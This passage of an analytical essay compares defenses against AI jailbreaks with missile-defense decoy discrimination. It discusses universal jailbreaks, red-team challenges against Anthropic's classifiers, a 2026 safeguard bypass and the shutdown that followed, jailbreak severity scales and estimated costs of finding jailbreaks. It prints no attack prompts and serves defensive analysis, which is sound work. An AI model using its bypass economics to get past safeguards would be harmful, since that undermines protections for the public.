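The classifier therefore can't provide the protection alone, and the company also has to notice when someone keeps trying. A person who kept trying until they had all ten answers would trigger about 23 blocks on average. If the company closed the account at the fifth block, the chance of getting all ten answers first would be about one in 600. The person could open another account, so the hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines bans with identity checks that make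 a new account harder to get.

Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measure a safeguard by the time it costs an attacker. Suppose that without safeguards a person would send r requests at a rate of Q per day. With safeguards, the person also needs time E(r) to get those requests answered, so the whole project takes

r/Q + E(r)

For example, a project that needs 60 requests takes 20 days at three a day. If getting around the safeguards adds a day for each request, the project takes 80 days. Even if every request would eventually succeed, the safeguards still prevent harm if most people would give up before finishing.

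The safety case also uses a different standard from missile defense. Wilkening asks how likely it is that no warhead gets through, whereas Clymer and colleagues ask whether the expected harm stays below a chosen level. Under their standard, the result can still be acceptable if some misuse succeeds, as long as it rarely leads to large-scale harm.

### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

A universal jailbreak is the shared cause that defeats a classifier at every step. In the example of ten answers, suppose there is a 1% chance that the person has a technique that works on every question. The chance of getting all ten answers with one try each rises from six in a million to about 1%, roughly 1,700 times as high. Nearly all of that risk comes from the universal jailbreak, so cutting the classifier's ordinary miss rate from 30% to 10% would make almost no difference.

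This is why Anthropic considers publicly available universal jailbreaks the most important threat to its ASL-3 safeguards. It defines the worst of these as ones that work on most questions in a domain and leave the model's answers detailed and accurate. A technique that gets past the classifier but makes the model's answers vague or wrong is less useful to someone building a weapon.

You can't judge the size of this risk from an average success rate alone, because wording that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Treating successes at that rate as independent would understate the risk, since it would give a person who needed ten answers about a three in 100 trillion chance of getting them all.

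A public challenge run by Anthropic gives some idea of how far success on one question carries over to others. Participants tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight. This would happen if 53% of the remaining people got through each further question, though some of the others may have stopped trying. Those who had seven answers still needed at least three hours of work to get the eighth. Jailbreaks therefore vary in how many questions they work on, and one that works broadly may still need adjusting for each question. The challenge used earlier classifiers than those Anthropic deployed, so the deployed ones may have been easier or harder to beat.

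Anthropic predicted that highly effective public universal jailbreaks would be available on 10 to 20 percent of days, or fewer. Over a 60-day project, that could mean six to twelve days of access. Whether this is tolerable depends on why the project needs dozens of queries over weeks. Losing access on most days is a serious obstacle if the person has to return with new questions whenever something goes wrong in the laboratory, but one day might be enough if they could ask everything in advance.

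Anthropic acknowledged that a person might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out later without the model. It thought continuing advice would help far more, but said it couldn't be confident about how likely the quicker route was. Its estimate also leaves out universal jailbreaks that someone finds and keeps secret. Anthropic judged it unlikely that an attacker would have one well before everyone else looking for them.

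If harm does take months, a universal jailbreak need not cause immediate disaster. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which all the safeguards suddenly stopped working. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, so a developer who corrected the problem within one month would have been in time. Clymer and colleagues call their model's parameters highly uncertain.

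### When one answer may be enough

The argument from many steps is weakest where a single answer is enough to cause most of the harm. Code that exploits an unknown flaw in widely used software is the obvious candidate, because an attacker who has it can use it against thousands of organizations without using the model again.

Anthropic's draft framework for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks gives higher ratings to techniques that work on many tasks, partly because a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack. But Anthropic can also raise the rating for one sufficiently severe output, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

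The value of such an output also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere, whereas a nuclear warhead is just as destructive when other people have one. Anthropic uses the Log4Shell vulnerability as an example. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would receive the lowest rating, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

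The bypass that Amazon researchers found in June 2026 was a miss of this harmless kind, according to Anthropic. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. But a miss that gives attackers nothing new can still seriously harm a company. The US government responded to the report by imposing export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all users. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 by the end of June, but Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

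An attacker with a valuable exploit usually still has to choose targets, get into their systems and avoid detection. The software's maker may also fix the flaw before the attacker has used it widely. These obstacles offer less protection against an experienced group, which may be able to do everything else and lack only the exploit.

The ASL-3 threat model concerns people with a basic scientific education. A state weapons program might have a laboratory full of specialists stuck on one problem, who might need one good answer instead of dozens. A more capable model might also give in one answer what an earlier model would have spread over many. Anthropic planned to watch for changes in how long someone would need access to a model to get significant help, which suggests that it didn't regard "dozens of queries" as a permanent figure.

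Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is difficult to justify when a small number of requests can cause significant harm. They leave open the problem of harms that happen too quickly for a developer to respond. Anthropic similarly says its protection is weaker against threats that need relatively little guidance.

But the missile standard isn't appropriate just because an attacker needs only one answer. A single convincing scam message from a model may be all a fraudster needs, but the damage is limited, as it is with a conventional warhead. A classifier that stops 85% of requests for such messages is useful, and demanding near-perfection would block a great deal of ordinary writing for little benefit.

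The missile standard fits when one answer could give someone the last thing they need to cause a catastrophe and nobody would have time to stop it. An exploit for software that runs a country's power grid could be such an answer if a skilled group had it, as could the solution to a problem holding up an advanced weapons program. A 5% miss rate is too high for requests like these, and averaging it with the results for scams and beginners' questions would hide the problem.

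## Which side adapts faster, and at what cost

A miss does less damage if the defender notices it and fixes the weakness before many people exploit it. AI developers can retrain a classifier within weeks, while a missile defense may wait a decade for a new interceptor. But people who look for jailbreaks also work faster than missile engineers and spend far less, so quick fixes may not put the defender ahead.

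### The JASON study

Congress ordered a study in the 2010 National Defense Authorization Act of how well US missile defenses could tell warheads from the objects around them. The Missile Defense Agency sponsored the work and gave the JASON scientists full access to its information. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010) covers the ground-based interceptors and the Navy's Aegis system. It deals only with the midcourse phase of flight because discrimination matters less in the other phases.

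Most of the study is still secret. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, obtained an eight-page summary in October 2016 through a freedom of information request, and the Pentagon withheld another 89 pages. Some of the evidence for the panel's findings is only in the classified version, so outsiders can't check all the reasoning behind them.

JASON judged that an attacker with enough time, money and skill could in principle deploy countermeasures too expensive for the defense to overcome. The panel was referring to the defense's marginal cost, which here means what the defense has to spend to cancel one more step by the attacker. If each extra countermeasure costs the attacker a and costs the defense d to cancel, the defense can keep up only if

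defense budget / attacker's budget ≥ d/a

Suppose a convincing decoy costs $1 million (an invented figure) and the defense fires four interceptors at it, at $70 million each. The defender then spends 280 times as much as the attacker (d/a = 280), and would run out of money first even with a hundred times the attacker's budget. Better sensors could lower d by letting the defender ignore the decoy, but the attacker could then build a better one.

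The panel qualified its finding with the words "in principle" and also found that much remained to be learned about how feasible and effective countermeasures would be in practice. It therefore didn't settle the dispute between the physicists, who think decoys are easy to build, and CSIS, which doubts that a government would trust untested decoys.

Some countermeasures cost nothing. JASON recalls that Iraq's Scud missiles tended to break up during reentry in the Gulf War. The debris and wobbling flight were effective against the Patriot defenses of the time, although nobody had planned them. The panel considered the simplest deliberate countermeasure to be launching enough missiles at one time and place to overwhelm the defense.

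JASON's advice assumes that the defense can't afford to match every countermeasure. It can still try to make using them "difficult, costly, and uncertain", though the panel added "if possible". The aim is to deter the attack, or at least to dissuade the attacker from using the most effective countermeasures. By this standard, a sensor that exposes only crude decoys could be worth buying, because it would force the attacker to build more complicated ones and worry about whether they work.

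### A design fixed for years

The Missile Defense Agency had learned about many of its weaknesses by the time JASON reported. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the government, had assembled a team of outside scientists to challenge the agency's theory of discrimination. The team began with no inside knowledge of the agency's technology but gained it later. In 2006 its recommendations overturned some long-held assumptions about the threat and what the defense would need. The agency accepted the findings and began new programs to act on them.

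Four years later, JASON found that the old approach was hard to abandon because expensive hardware was already in place and the agency couldn't easily change the contracts that supported it. The threat kept growing, and the panel warned that the agency's plans might fall behind before anyone carried them out. It also warned that the agency, which it described as "not agile and flexible", might struggle to keep up with opponents' development of decoys. The Pentagon's own test office has similarly said that test targets develop more slowly than the threats they represent.

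When the summary came out in 2016, the Federation of American Scientists couldn't tell whether the agency had followed the panel's recommendations. The hardware has changed slowly since then. The new discrimination radar in Alaska did not track a live ICBM-type target until 2025, and the next interceptor is due no earlier than 2030, at least 24 years after the outside team changed the agency's mind.

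Missile attackers adapt slowly too. A country that wants a new decoy has to design it, fit it into the missile and decide whether to risk a flight test that other countries can watch. But it can study a defense that will stay much the same for decades, and it only needs the decoy ready by the day it chooses to attack.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

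On Friday, June 12, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. The letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30. The controls applied to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

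Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that on June 26 the government again allowed some US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned for everyone on July 1, after 19 days, with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested and approved the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to the Miami Herald.

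Anthropic hasn't said how long it took to train the classifier. The 19 days also included an investigation, negotiations with the government and outside testing, so the technical work may have been much quicker. Even 19 days is far shorter than the time it takes to replace an interceptor.

Part of this speed came from accepting more false positives, so the new classifier more often flags honest users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how large the increase was, which makes the 99% hard to interpret. A classifier could block the technique by recognizing it precisely or by flagging nearly every request to look for bugs. The complaints about coding suggest that the new classifier was somewhere in between.

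If every repair makes a classifier a little stricter, the false positives accumulate. With a starting rate F₀ and an increase of e for each repair, the rate after n repairs is

F₀ + ne

In an invented example, a classifier that starts by flagging 0.05% of harmless requests and adds 0.01 percentage points with each repair would flag 0.25% after 20 repairs, five times as many. This increase in false positives is probably the closest equivalent to a missile defense running out of interceptors. A missile defense can't recover the interceptors it has fired, but a developer can reduce false positives by training a more precise classifier, as Anthropic did for biology in August.

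The emergency may also have been smaller than it looked. Anthropic found that less capable models could match Fable 5's results, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 could match the report's one demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

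A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic instead. The source told Axios that "this would have never happened" if the company had fixed the problem or paused access rather than dismissing the finding as isolated.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have worked on harder tasks that the researchers didn't try. That possibility was a reason to investigate quickly. But on the public evidence, the shutdown did far more damage than the jailbreak. Someone who wanted to disrupt an AI company could conclude that a jailbreak doesn't have to unlock anything dangerous, as long as it frightens a government into taking the model away from its users.

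### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic argued afterwards that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Developers therefore couldn't agree on which ones to fix first, and governments had no standard for when to act. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale based on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models. The score is lower if an expert has to pick out the few useful answers from many bad ones.
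- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Success on the first or second try scores high, while a need for skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

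In the draft that Anthropic published in July, evaluators add up the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, evaluators stop there and give it the lowest level. Otherwise, they may raise the final level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it.

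If weaker models can do everything the Amazon technique unlocked, the technique's capability gain would be zero or close to it. Using the scale, Anthropic and the government would have had a shared reason to treat the report as calling for a routine repair. They might still have disagreed about the score, but they would have been arguing about the same question.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also set up a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels for reporting jailbreaks. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed rating jailbreaks on a scale like CVSS, which security teams use for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

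A jailbreak that scores low on the severity scale is much like the countermeasure that JASON wanted to force on attackers. It takes skill, many tries and months of specialist work, and it produces unreliable answers. Anthropic similarly says its classifiers are meant to make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". But while JASON wanted to influence attackers before they acted, the scale ranks jailbreaks that someone has already found, so that developers and governments can respond in proportion. It could deter attackers only indirectly, if they expected developers to fix the most valuable jailbreaks quickly.

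Uncertainty also deters a missile attacker more than someone trying a jailbreak, because a government can't practice against the real defense the way a jailbreaker can. Once the model answers, the jailbreaker's remaining uncertainty is whether the answer is correct, which can be a serious obstacle for a beginner but much less of one for an expert.

JASON's advice has no counterpart to capability gain, which is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do that they couldn't do before. An AI developer can reasonably delay fixing some jailbreaks because they unlock nothing new. This reduces the work of adapting, but it depends on someone judging the gain correctly.

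At present that somebody is usually the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers like to advertise how well their models resist outside testers, which gives them a reason to understate the severity of what those testers find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the new scale but want independent experts to be able to overrule a developer's score.

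### What imitation costs the attacker

Older research on military AI suggested that fooling a classifier could be surprisingly expensive. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organization RAND imagined an enemy trying to hide something valuable from US surveillance in the early 2020s. They tested disguises against AI systems that analyze photographs, radar images and intercepted speech, and left decoys for later work.

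On a computer, the disguises took little effort to make and worked well. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker had to guess at its design and collect separate training data, so keeping the details secret helped the defender only a little.

The researchers designed colorful patches to confuse systems that detect vehicles from the air. Adding the patches to digital images reduced detection almost to zero, but they worked much less well in the physical world. The team printed them, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches caused some errors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. To hide from an aircraft at a realistic distance, an enemy might need patches the size of football fields.

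Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied, and that simpler methods were often cheaper and worked better. In the speech experiments, a sophisticated attack reduced a speaker-identification system's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while recording the voice at a lower sampling rate reduced it to 32%.

These results are a poor guide to how much effort a jailbreak takes. The difficulty came from paint, distance and camera angles, and the researchers assumed that the enemy couldn't break into the military's network to alter the images directly. Someone attacking an AI model types directly into the system, so the experiments on a computer are closer to their situation than the test with the Jeep in the desert.

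More recent tests give prices for AI models themselves. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit led by Gleave, built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak methods and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

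| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks, $58 for every domain tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; more than $14,000 |

The same attacks cost at least 240 times as much against the strongest models as against the weakest. FAR.AI attributes the difference to more than a year of investment in layered defenses, and says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which a defense exists. If that is right, developers can make jailbreaks difficult and costly, as JASON hoped to do with decoys, without a scientific breakthrough.

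A cost of $14,000 would stop a curious amateur but hardly inconvenience a state or a well-organized criminal group. It is also the cost for someone using one particular toolkit with little effort. FAR.AI found that real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. Five days after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had resisted attack.

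An attacker refused by one model can try another. Someone who can spend $58 on Grok 4.5 has no reason to spend $14,000 on Fable 5 if Grok 4.5 is capable enough for the job. A missile attacker can't switch defenses this way, because the target determines which defense the missile has to get past. One developer's improvements therefore fully protect the public only against misuse that requires that developer's model.

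Some jailbreak attempts still succeed against newer models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt will obtain help with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 51% against Astra and 95% against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a request that fails once will often fail again when slightly reworded, and the developer may close the account before all 50 are made. Still, a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection when another attempt costs a few cents.

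### Quick repair against quick retries

Zhang and colleagues took their precedent from the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. A side did well if it quickly recognized that a device had failed and replaced it. For military AI, they estimated that developing a fix would take days to weeks and installing new software only hours. The time needed to notice an attack was "highly variable" and depended partly on luck.

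They also showed how effective a repair can be once the defender knows what to fix. In simulated radar images, small reflectors placed on vehicles reduced a detection system's score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the system on images that included reflectors raised the score to 56%. The researchers concluded that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it. Unlike a disguise, a decoy has to attract attention to work, so each one that the defender later recognizes as harmless can become a training example.

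A simple model shows how these times combine. Suppose an attacker needs S days to find a working jailbreak, the developer needs D days to notice it and R days to repair it, and the attacker then starts again. The share of days on which the attacker has a working jailbreak is

(D + R) / (S + D + R)

The table uses invented numbers.

| Days to find a jailbreak (S) | Days to notice it (D) | Days to repair it (R) | Share of days with a working jailbreak |
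|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 14 | 59% |
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 51% |
| 30 | 3 | 14 | 36% |
| 120 | 30 | 14 | 27% |
| 120 | 3 | 1 | 3% |

Cutting the repair from two weeks to one day barely helps if the developer takes a month to notice the problem. Faster detection helps more, and so does making the next jailbreak harder to find. Anthropic earlier predicted that highly effective public universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days, which is a demanding target. To stay within 20 percent, the search for each new jailbreak would have to take at least four times as long as noticing and repairing the last one. To stay within 10 percent, it would have to take at least nine times as long. If noticing and repairing took two weeks, the search would have to take at least eight weeks for the 20 percent limit and 18 weeks for the 10 percent limit.

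The model favors the defender in one respect by assuming that the attacker stops looking after finding one jailbreak. A careful attacker would keep a few in reserve and switch to another as soon as the first stopped working.

An attacker can get around a repair that covers only one wording by rewording the request that afternoon, but has to find a different idea if the classifier learns to recognize a whole class of techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google is less optimistic and told researchers that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The 99% figure for Fable 5 doesn't help decide between these views, because it covers only the technique in the Amazon report, not variations that someone might develop in response.

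Developers often depend on outsiders to tell them about jailbreaks, but many make reporting hard. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks in August 2026, and most of their programs required researchers to sign strict confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's new program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 was an exception, since anyone could join without signing one. Google DeepMind, Meta and Grok's developer excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws.

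In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent Grok's developer a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. Even if an engineer could update the software in hours, it will be fixed no faster than a missile program if nobody reads the report. This failure resembles the one JASON found at the Missile Defense Agency, where the obstacle was often the organization and its commitments.

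Quick repair thus favors the defender most clearly against public jailbreaks, which the developer can find as easily as the attackers can, and against people who lack the skill to develop their own. It helps much less against a skilled group that keeps its method secret and uses it sparingly. Nobody can say how often each situation occurs, because developers don't routinely publish how long their repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to collect and publish repair times for every model. For now, the best-documented repair is the one to Fable 5, which was atypical because one of the world's largest companies reported the flaw and the US government kept the model offline until Anthropic had fixed it.

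## What tests have shown about each defense

When attackers keep the weaknesses they find secret, a developer has to find them by testing before it can repair them. The US midcourse missile defense has had 20 intercept tests since 1999, which mostly tested whether an interceptor works and can hit a target whose appearance engineers have programmed into the interceptor. Misuse classifiers have faced hundreds of thousands of attempts by people who chose their own wording and changed it when it failed. This is a much harder test, though it also leaves a lot unknown.

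### Twenty attempts at an intercept

In 1997 and 1998, before attempting any intercepts, the program flew kill vehicles past groups of objects in space to record how they looked. The sensors couldn't tell some of the objects from the mock warhead. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, found that the program left those objects out of later tests and used decoys that were easy to recognize. Wright worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed expanding the system, but much of the evidence comes from Pentagon briefings and videos.

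The first successful intercept, in October 1999, used a balloon decoy that appeared about six times as bright as the warhead to the kill vehicle's infrared sensor. According to CSIS, data from the test range guided the interceptor instead of the program's own sensors. Two tests in 2002 added small balloons that were much dimmer than the warhead. Engineers programmed the expected appearance of each object into the kill vehicle, so it only had to match what it observed to a short list. In a real attack, the defender wouldn't have this list because the enemy would decide how the objects look.

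A mishap in a July 2000 test suggests how much the system depended on that list. A decoy balloon didn't deploy properly, and the program's director, Ronald Kadish, said in front of a television crew, "This presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect." The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so the test didn't show whether it could have handled the faulty balloon.

*Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (George Lewis and Grego, 2021), written for the American Physical Society study group, lists the first 19 tests. The table combines that list with Wright's details and adds the December 2023 test.

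| Years | Tests | Intercepts | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 8 | 5 | Balloons clearly brighter or dimmer than the warhead |
| 2004–2005 | 2 | 0 | Interceptors never launched |
| 2006–2008 | 3 | 2 | None in two tests; failed to deploy in the third |
| 2010–2013 | 3 | 0 | Planned, but the interceptors failed |
| 2014–2023 | 4 | 4 | Two in 2014, probably one in 2017, possibly one in 2019 |
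| Total | 20 | 11 | |

The total of 11 excludes a 2006 test, counted here as a failure, in which the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow. The Missile Defense Agency scores the test as a hit, which would make the total 12, but the Pentagon's test office scores it as "no kill".

The nine failures, like the successes, provide little evidence about decoys. Two interceptors never left the ground, three kill vehicles failed to separate from their rockets, one had a fault in its sensor's cooling, two had guidance problems, and one struck the glancing blow. Lewis and Grego list no case in which a kill vehicle chose the wrong object, but this is not encouraging because the choice was not difficult.

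Even the plain success rate is uncertain after so few tests. If all 20 had been trials of the same system, 11 intercepts would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 34% to 74% (a 95% confidence interval). In fact the first ten tests used prototypes, and the last four tests all succeeded, so the current interceptors may be better than the total suggests. But four successes in a row are weak evidence too. A system with success rate s passes n independent tests in a row with probability

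sⁿ

A system that succeeds 47% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in four tests in a row.

The 2017 test was the first against a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. Vice Admiral Jim Syring, who directed the Missile Defense Agency, called it realistic and said it replicated a threat the agency was worried about, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. The range was more realistic than in earlier tests, but the agency's video appears to show one decoy much dimmer than the warhead and a rocket stage much brighter than it, so the warhead would again have been easy to pick out. In 2019 the agency fired two interceptors less than a minute apart. The first destroyed the warhead, and the second hit another object as planned.

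The testers made the warhead easy to hit in other ways. In 2017 they spun it steadily so that its brightness didn't fluctuate. A tumbling warhead would flicker. The program had planned to test against one in 2001 and 2002, but according to Wright it still hadn't by the end of 2018. In one 2001 test, the missile seems to have released its objects almost in line with the approaching kill vehicle, which kept them all in the sensor's narrow field of view. According to the American Physical Society group, the agency timed every successful test so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background.

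### The midcourse system since December 2023

The midcourse system's most recent intercept came on December 11, 2023. The interceptor hit an intermediate-range target that a C-17 transport plane released over the Pacific, Janes reported. It was the first flight test of an upgraded interceptor that can leave its third rocket stage unlit, which lets it engage missiles over a wider range of positions. Northrop Grumman, which supplies the interceptor's rocket, called the test the program's "final slated flight test".

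There is no public sign of another live intercept by the ground-based midcourse system since. The Pentagon test office's list for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) contains none, although an Aegis interceptor hit a medium-range target in December 2024. The ground-based system came closest in the June 2025 trial of the new radar in Alaska, but it only simulated an engagement. The study group's February 2025 count of 11 in 20 therefore still appears to be complete.

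Golden Dome's first large tests focused on software and command, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said the tests were meant to check the links that carry information from sensors to weapons. Those links have to work, but even a perfect link will pass on a wrong identification. Collins has promised that the Missile Defense Agency's work on Golden Dome will include "operationally realistic flight testing". For the midcourse system, that would mean testing against decoys that the kill vehicle has no description of.

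### The Pentagon test office's assessment

The most favorable official finding comes from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office evaluates weapons independently of the agencies that build them. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 assessment, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, repeats that the midcourse system has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a few missiles with simple countermeasures. The finding covers missiles with ranges above 3,000 kilometers and assumes that every sensor is available. The public assessment gives no probability of success. DOT&E planned to provide more information in a classified report in February 2026.

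DOT&E has defined complex countermeasures as "use of target dynamics and penetration aids", and target dynamics include tumbling. By that definition, a warhead that tumbled only because nobody had stabilized it might not count as "simple", so it could fall outside what the office says the system has demonstrated.

The rest of the assessment is much less favorable. DOT&E names five main challenges:

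- flight and ground tests need realistic, up-to-date threats
- the simulations need independent approval and a clear account of their limits
- the system has to withstand cyberattacks
- its parts have to work together better in an engagement
- the test ranges and their instruments need upgrades

These are the same five as a year earlier, and DOT&E had written then, too, that the list hadn't changed since the previous year.

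The first challenge bears most directly on decoys. Since fiscal 2021, DOT&E has warned that adversaries develop new threats faster than the agency develops test targets and computer models of them. It found that tests and simulations had included only a limited variety of realistic countermeasures, electronic attacks, debris and numbers of incoming missiles. It also wrote that the agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability when it should reproduce the conditions of an attack. DOT&E wants the agency to study "parametric" targets, whose features testers could vary quickly and systematically. An AI developer does something similar when it generates thousands of variations on a harmful request.

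Because there are so few flight tests, most of the evidence about the whole system has to come from simulations. The agency had been building a digital model of an entire engagement, from detection to intercept, but it removed the funding in fiscal 2024 and didn't restore it in 2025. According to DOT&E, the system's effectiveness "cannot be fully assessed without such a tool". Engineers also need real tests to check a model against. If every live decoy has been easy to recognize, they can't confirm that the model would predict the right result for a difficult one.

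Congress's audit office found a similar problem with the next interceptor, which the Missile Defense Agency was testing in simulations that didn't fully represent how the military would use it (GAO, 2024). The American Physical Society group cites earlier audits that found the agency had written its own models of enemy threats without validation from the Defense Intelligence Agency, so the defender was effectively deciding how clever its opponent would be.

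Independent reviewers have approved the agency's models at a faster rate, though significant gaps remain. In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests. The agency has since obtained all the money to replace one test ship and part of the money to replace another, and has begun planning more frequent tests. It expects the new ships to be fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031.

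### Why there are so few tests, and why they are easy

Published costs for seven tests between 2008 and 2019 range from $210 million to $360 million. The Missile Defense Agency also needs targets, ships, instruments and trained crews. For safety reasons, it can't fly a target along the whole path of a North Korean attack while using the sensors that would defend against one. Pentagon testing officials have said that more frequent tests would require more staff and a bigger test range.

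The military tests other important weapons more often. According to the American Physical Society group, the Navy flew its Trident II submarine missile dozens of times before deploying it in 1990 and still fires about five a year. The comparison is a little unfair because a Trident test doesn't need a second missile to act as the enemy, but it shows that the government will pay for regular flights when it wants to know that a missile works.

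Suppose the Pentagon wanted to be 95% confident that an interceptor succeeds at least 90% of the time. If every test succeeded, it would need the smallest n for which

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which is 29 tests. At $200 million to $300 million each, they would cost $5.8 billion to $8.7 billion, and at the pace of the past 25 years they would take about 36 years. That would cover only one set of conditions, and a single failure would raise the number needed.

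There is a good engineering reason for easy tests. The early flights were mainly meant to prove that one object could ram another in space, and difficult decoys would have made failures harder to explain. With only one test every few years, engineers reasonably want to change one thing at a time. But this reason gets weaker the longer a program goes without testing against difficult decoys.

The agency also uses tests to send what it calls "a credible message to the international community," which, according to its position as quoted by the study group, makes missiles less valuable to adversaries. If so, a public failure could weaken deterrence, and an agency that believes this will hesitate to attempt a test it might fail. In 2021 the Missile Defense Agency advertised 92 successes in 112 intercept attempts since 2001. That total combines the midcourse system with Aegis, THAAD and Patriot,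 which mostly defend against shorter-range missiles, and the combined success rate is considerably higher than the midcourse system's alone.

### How people have tested misuse classifiers

In the first large test of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, described in the 2025 paper, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months attacking a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model protected by a prototype of the classifiers. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered prizes of up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten. Participants could use any approach they liked, but none found such a jailbreak.

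The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic then built a more lenient version, which reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test with 10,000 machine-written prompts. People spent 3,000 hours attacking the stricter prototype, not this version, although the two results are often cited together.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack an updated version for a week. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four completed the challenge, which had eight questions about chemical weapons, and one of them used a single universal jailbreak. The difference from the earlier result could be due to a more lenient classifier, a larger and more varied crowd, different questions or luck.

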